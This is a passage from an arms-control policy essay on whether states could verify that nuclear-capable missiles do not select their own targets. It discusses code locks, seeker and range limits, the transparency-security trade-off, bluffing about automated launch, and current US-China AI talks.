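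The rule also doesn't suit submarines on patrol, which have to carry their warheads. States that keep land-based missiles ready for immediate launch would have to give up that readiness. The rule works better for dual-capable missiles and aircraft, because they can perform their conventional missions while the nuclear warheads remain elsewhere.

### Locks that need a code

A code lock inside a nuclear weapon prevents it from arming until it receives the right code. The United States calls its version a permissive action link. If only a head of government or a senior commander can release the code, neither a crew nor software can use the weapon without it. The "code enabling switch" that technicians removed from the converted B-52s was presumably part of the equipment for sending such codes from the aircraft to the weapon.

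The lock controls whether the warhead can explode, not where. A missile crew would normally enter the code before launch, so if the missile then chose a different target, its warhead would already be unlocked. A lock would limit target selection only if the code unlocked the warhead for a particular place, like an arming circuit that works only near the stored target.

Inspectors would have trouble checking even an ordinary code lock, because it is inside the part of the weapon that states guard most closely. The host could demonstrate a training version that would not arm without the code, but inspectors would have to take the host's word that the real warheads worked the same way. They could more easily examine the code equipment on the launcher or aircraft, but this would not show whether the warhead needed a code.

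A lock's code, like the authorisation code for a checkpoint, does not prove that a human entered it. The owner could set up a computer within minutes to supply the code automatically, with no visible change. Even if a person enters the code, that person might be acting on a machine's conclusion. Russia's Perimeter system, as Depp and Scharre describe it, would detect a nuclear attack with sensors and wait for a signal from senior commanders. If none came, it would pass launch authority to a relatively junior officer. A code lock that this officer could open would satisfy a rule that a human must enter the code.

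Locks help protect against theft and unauthorised use, and they make it harder for faulty software to start a nuclear attack on its own. They do not restrict conventional missions, which need no nuclear code.

### Why missiles are the hard case

No missile has a crew, so a ban on uncrewed nuclear delivery would ban every nuclear missile. Depp and Scharre avoid this by exempting missiles, because launching one is already a decision to strike. This approach deals well with the danger of a nuclear-armed drone wandering on patrol, but it leaves open whether a person chooses the target. If a commander fired a DF-26 at a group of ships, the commander would have decided to attack, but the missile's software might select which ship to hit. The exemption would therefore cover many of the weapons most likely to raise the question of autonomous targeting.

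Cruise missiles caused a similar problem in the SALT II talks. The foreword to Huisken's study of the negotiations says that nobody can reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or type of warhead from its exterior, its test flights or the platform that carries it. SALT II tried to distinguish cruise missiles from unarmed pilotless aircraft by requiring visible differences and forbidding conversions between them. Distinguishing a missile whose target is chosen by a human from one that selects its own target would be even harder.

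A visible rule for missiles would have to restrict their range or the equipment that helps them find targets or communicate with their operators. Each restriction would also deprive the owner of capabilities unrelated to autonomous targeting.

| Rule for nuclear-capable missiles | What an inspector checks | What the owner loses | How the owner could reverse it | Autonomy left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
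| No outward-looking seeker | The nose, with the launch canister open | Accuracy and the ability to hit ships | Fit a different nose section, perhaps in hours if it already has one | Switching between stored targets |
| A working data link | The antenna and the missile's response to a test command | Radio silence in flight | Load software that ignores the link, perhaps in minutes | Any choice the software makes without using the link |
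| A limit on range | The missile's size and fuel, and its test flights | The ability to strike from a safe distance | Build or bring back longer-range missiles, probably over months | Any choice between targets within range |

The range limit would shorten the time between a human's last look at the target and the missile's arrival. A cruise missile travelling at 900 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to fly 600 kilometres, the SALT II threshold. A ship with a top speed of 56 kilometres an hour could move about 37 kilometres in that time, so the missile would have to search a large area. If the missile's range were only 75 kilometres, it would arrive in five minutes and the ship could have moved less than 5 kilometres. Even then, the missile might find two ships and have to choose between them, and few states would want a nuclear missile they had to launch from so close.

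A ban on seekers seems the most useful of the three. A missile without a seeker cannot search for a new target, and inspectors could check the nose without reading any code. But China would have to give up the DF-26's anti-ship role unless it split the missile into a conventional version with a seeker and a nuclear version without one. To make the difference functional, China could give the conventional version front fittings that do not accept a nuclear warhead.

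China would then lose the ability to put either a nuclear or a conventional warhead on the same missile, which is one of the DF-26's main advantages. It could also build adapters in secret. It would probably want to test them, though, and inspectors might find one if they could choose which canisters to open. As long as the two versions stayed different, inspectors would not have to examine the conventional version's targeting software. They would still need some assurance that the nuclear version could not switch between the targets stored in its memory.

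## What states would have to disclose, and whether they would

To let outsiders confirm that a nuclear DF-26 cannot switch between stored targets, China would have to show them how the missile handles its target data. An adversary might use that information to defeat the missile. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this conflict the transparency-security trade-off and use it to explain why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

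### Why proof of compliance exposes weaknesses

Vaynman (2021) explains in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that an agreement has to give each state enough information to detect a violation, but not so much that it shifts the balance of power. Sometimes no amount of information meets both conditions. To prove that a weapon is not at any of its bases, a state has to say where the bases are, and an enemy could use that list to plan an attack. Inspectors may also learn things that have nothing to do with the agreement. An inspector who visits a naval base to look at one ship can see the others, and the dust on the inspector's shoes may reveal more. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely did some intelligence work, which both sides quietly accepted.

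States avoid the trade-off when they can check compliance by satellite, because satellites collect the same images with or without an agreement. But satellites cannot detect software. A change to a targeting program is among the easiest violations to hide, and Vaynman also expects agreements to be less likely in such cases because inspectors need more access.

Even a state that detected a violation might not say so. Vaynman cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson that found states hesitate to reveal a violation when doing so would expose how they learned of it. If American spies had stolen the DF-26's code and found autonomous targeting in it, the United States might prefer to keep quiet and work out how to fool the missile.

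Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) summarises their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold many unrelated trade secrets. Inspectors need more access when prohibited and permitted uses are hard to distinguish, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely integrated into other activities. Agreement is least likely when both are true.

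Space technology had both problems by the late 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and armed forces and companies were coming to depend on satellites for many purposes. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that information disclosed in inspections could "create an unacceptable risk".

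Vaynman and Volpe mainly compare military uses with civilian ones, but an inspector of a DF-26 would have to tell two military functions apart. Their reasoning still applies, and guidance software presents both problems. The same hardware can run software with or without autonomous targeting, and a state may use much of the same software in weapons that have no nuclear role. If the United States opened the F-35A's targeting software to inspectors, it would also expose the conventional missions of every allied air force that flies the aircraft. A nuclear warhead has far fewer uses, so measuring one reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. That is probably one reason Moscow let American inspectors take neutron readings from its missiles, while neither side opened its guidance code.

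### What an enemy could do with the code

Guidance code could help an enemy jam, deceive or intercept a missile. It may show which satellite signals the missile uses, how much interference makes it reject them and what it does next. If the code identifies an aircraft carrier partly by the spacing of a few strong radar reflections, the enemy could deceive the seeker by putting reflectors with the same spacing on a barge. A missile that always makes one of four evasive turns at a certain distance from its target is easier to hit once the defender has learned the turns from the code.

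The host could limit the damage by changing the software after an inspection, but some of what the inspectors learned would stay useful for years, because replacing a seeker or an antenna takes much longer than editing code. Code stored in read-only memory would also be slow to change.

Some parts of the software are much less sensitive. The host could probably publish the routine that locks the target memory at launch, because knowing that only an authorised command can change the target does not help anyone build a decoy. The routine that searches for a lost target would be harder to disclose, because inspectors would need to know whether it can settle on a new ship, and a decoy designer would want to know what makes it do so. Vaynman calls the trade-off immutable when the same information proves compliance and exposes the weakness.

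Where the two can be separated, Vaynman recommends "demonstrable control", which means limiting what inspectors collect and letting the host confirm that the limit works. A device that computes a hash comes close, since both sides know the method and the inspectors leave with only 64 characters. Letting inspectors read code on a screen gives the host much less control, because it cannot check what they remember. Inspectors may also have secrets to protect, since proving that an instrument collects nothing extra can mean revealing how it works.

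### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better instruments can make this problem worse. His example is a hypothetical agreement about AI training rather than weapons. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computing, and let the other monitor it.

The monitored state would worry about what its records revealed when combined. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable the country's computers are. The other side could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. If the monitored state released less data to protect itself, the other side would be less sure of its compliance and would ask for more access, which would make the monitored state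 more afraid of spying. Daley concludes that a "technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

Missile inspections could start the same cycle. Comparing hashes shows when code has changed, even though a hash does not reveal the code itself. Suppose the United States tested a new jammer near China, and two months later the hash was different on every DF-26. American analysts might reasonably conclude that the jammer had worked and that China had fixed the problem.

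A better instrument can destroy an agreement, as the example below shows with invented numbers. Suppose the inspecting state will accept a measure only if it misses a violation less than 40% of the time, and the host will accept one only if it does less than 10 points of harm to the host's security.

| Measure | Chance of missing a violation | Harm to the host | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
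| Telemetry | 70% | 3 | The host only |
| Access to control connections | 35% | 8 | Both |
| All the code | 20% | 30 | The inspecting state only |

Both sides can accept access to the control connections. If new analysis software reduced the chance of missing a violation there to 25%, but also showed the inspecting state more of the missile's weaknesses, raising the harm to 12, the host would refuse. Unless telemetry had improved a great deal, the two sides would then have no measure they could agree on. An instrument that revealed less without missing more violations would make agreement easier, which is why Daley wants designers to test how much information their monitoring systems leak.

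The comparison with AI training is imperfect. Daley points out that a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power, so outsiders can see some signs of it. A targeting program has no such signs, so missile inspectors would need more access from the start. But a missile in storage produces far fewer records than a data centre, so an adversary would have fewer to combine.

The 40% limit in the example is a political choice. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but Daley notes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would tolerate. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

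Opponents of that ban could point out that a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, which was possible, though nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous targeting would have an easier job because they could always suggest another place to hide a few lines of code. A legislature could then demand access that no host would allow, and call the treaty unverifiable when the host refused.

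### Five disclosures, from least to most intrusive

A host could disclose much less than all its code. The table covers the case where the other side can ask questions about each disclosure but has no other access.

| Disclosure | What it reveals | What stays unknown | What secret it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A declaration of which functions are automated | What the state says its missile can do after launch | Whether the declaration is true | Which missiles depend on a data link or a seeker |
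| Test notifications and telemetry | When tests happen, and how the aim point moved in each | What other software the missile could carry | Accuracy, manoeuvres and the pace of development |
| A demonstration | How one missile behaves in chosen situations | Its behaviour elsewhere, and whether other missiles are the same | Which decoys and jammers work |
| Access to control connections | Which parts can change the target | What the closed parts do with the data they receive | Where a hacker might break in |
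| Software that inspectors have examined and sealed | What the opened routines do, and whether they have changed | What the closed routines do, and any change since the last visit | Faults in the opened code, and when the host updates it |

A declaration is the least burdensome option for the host, but it is only as clear as its wording. Su and colleagues found that countries understand even basic terms differently. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software for technical command systems. The American definition also covers the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning, and directing forces. If both governments declared that their systems contained no AI, the American declaration would cover more than the Chinese one.

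A form about specific functions would avoid some of this confusion. On it, a state might declare what can change the stored target after launch, choosing from four answers: nothing, an operator's command, the seeker, or another onboard program. China could give one answer for the DF-26's role against airfields and another for its role against ships. The other side could not check the answers without more access, but it would have a definite statement to compare with flight tests and intelligence. If the statement proved false, the host could not easily blame a misunderstanding.

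If the host chooses the situations for a demonstration, it can avoid any that would reveal autonomous targeting. But inspectors who choose the situations can use them to do research for their own navy. For example, they might ask the host to place a barge with radar reflectors near the intended target, supposedly to see whether the missile would switch to it, and learn whether the barge would work as a decoy in a war. The host could refuse to show how the seeker behaves near decoys, but inspectors would then miss the situations in which the seeker is most likely to pick the wrong ship.

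Access to the control connections is more intrusive than a demonstration, but it might do the host less harm. Inspectors could learn that the seeker cannot write to the target memory, and they would not have to learn how it recognises a ship. They would not learn whether the seeker could steer the missile towards a different ship without changing the stored target. A host that mainly feared decoys might prefer to open the connections, while one that mainly feared cyberattacks might prefer a demonstration.

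### When a state wants others to believe in automation

This section has so far assumed that the host wants to show that its weapons are under human control. But some states might gain from convincing their enemies that they are not. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation. It is easier to believe if a computer will launch the missiles automatically, because the leader who made the threat can no longer back down.

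Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report an experiment on whether such threats work. They surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Everyone read about an imaginary 2030 crisis in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some respondents, chosen at random, read that a Russian system would launch automatically if its sensors detected NATO intervention. The others read that humans would control the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz then asked whether the threat was credible and whether Britain should back down.

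When the system was automated, members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch, and MPs were nine points more likely to support backing down. But on average the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, which is odd if automation works by making threats credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have supported backing down because they felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer.

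The result for MPs is also statistically weak if each of them read one version and gave one answer. With 50 MPs in each group, the standard error of the difference (roughly the size of gap that chance alone tends to produce) would be as much as:

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10

This is 10 percentage points, slightly more than the effect. With 500 members of the public in each group, it would be about 3 points, so a difference of 13 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

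Respondents in the experiment were told that the system existed, but a real government would have to persuade its enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz doubt that a government would share source code to prove its claim, because an enemy might find a weakness in the code. A government could therefore bluff, claiming to have a system it lacks to try to get the benefit of automation without the danger. They think public statements might make the claim more credible, since a leader caught bluffing would be harder to believe the next time.

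The experiment tested automated launch decisions, not targeting. A state could have a different reason to exaggerate autonomous targeting. An enemy may be more willing to risk war if it believes it can stop a cruise missile by jamming the missile's data link. The missile's owner might hint that the missile can find a target without the link, even if it cannot. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a claim would deter an enemy.

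Bluffing makes a refusal to allow inspections harder to interpret. A state might refuse because it is hiding autonomous targeting, because it is protecting its seeker from decoys, or because inspectors would discover that its missile is less capable than it has claimed. Suppose 95% of states with autonomous targeting would refuse an inspection, and so would 80% of states without it. If an observer starts with an estimate of 20%, Bayes' rule gives the new estimate after a refusal:

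0.95 × 0.2 ÷ (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.8) ≈ 23%

A refusal barely changes the estimate. If the state agreed to the inspection, the estimate would fall to about 6% before the inspectors arrived. The percentages are again invented, and a state confident of deceiving the inspectors would also agree. But if most states would refuse for ordinary military reasons, a refusal should not count as an admission.

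### What governments might accept now

Russia is unlikely to open a guidance computer to inspectors. It opposes intrusive inspections even for counting weapons, according to *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists. China has consistently rejected talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear arms because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report that after the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, Vladimir Putin said the joint declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

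FAS proposes doing without inspectors. The United States and Russia would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and help each other's satellites see their weapons. Each side could open silo doors when a satellite passed over, paint unique codes on mobile launchers and bombers, and uncover the front of a missile so that the other side could count the warheads. FAS thinks an informal version might also attract China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan.

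The plan is a sensible way to count launchers, but it could not verify software. FAS accepts that satellite images could not show whether an uncovered warhead was real or a decoy, only that the missile carried no more warheads than were displayed. They would reveal even less about a targeting program, which can't be seen from outside. The plan could help verify some of the rules on observable things that might replace a rule on software. For example, FAS suggests using radar satellites to watch the traffic around warhead stores, which would help to check that warheads stayed away from dual-capable missiles. A host might also uncover a missile's nose to show that it had no seeker, though the host could fit a false nose beforehand.

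States could also examine their own weapons without admitting outsiders. A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent check that a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed country to hold reviews that take account of AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but those assumptions may no longer hold. The article also says that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because that person may be relying on AI to interpret a warning or may have too little time to question it.

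A national review team, unlike foreign inspectors, could have the access to read all the guidance code, question the engineers and search for unintended ways a seeker might change the target. This could make a missile safer even if no other country knew about the review. But the review would not assure an adversary, who would have to trust the host's summary. It would also be of little use against deliberate cheating, since a government that wanted autonomous targeting would not regard it as a fault.

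Governments could share the methods of their reviews without sharing the results. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a common procedure for American agencies, including staged cyberattacks and tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. It mainly covers command systems and warhead maintenance, but a similar procedure could cover missiles. If the United States and China exchanged test plans without the results, each would learn which failures the other took seriously, but not whether the other's missiles had passed.

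The main diplomatic opening is between the United States and China. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency.

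Nothing in Bessent's description would let either country inspect a weapon. The two governments also describe their leaders' November understanding on human control slightly differently. Bessent said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". In the account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", with no mention of military action. Bessent also described a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but he announced no negotiations.

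American and Chinese officials could still use the dialogue to prepare for an AI error by working through scenarios, without revealing any code. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how such an error could start or worsen a war. Officials could discuss, for example, what each country would do if a dual-capable missile on a conventional mission hit the wrong ship, and what the missile's owner could say over the incident channel in the first hour to show that nobody had chosen that target.

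Technical cooperation would probably take longer. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that developed and tested methods for detecting nuclear explosions for two decades before states used them in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Its members could practise on earthquakes, which are not secret. Engineers working on missile inspections would also need something to practise on that reveals no secrets, such as a mock guidance computer that both countries built together and would never put in a weapon.
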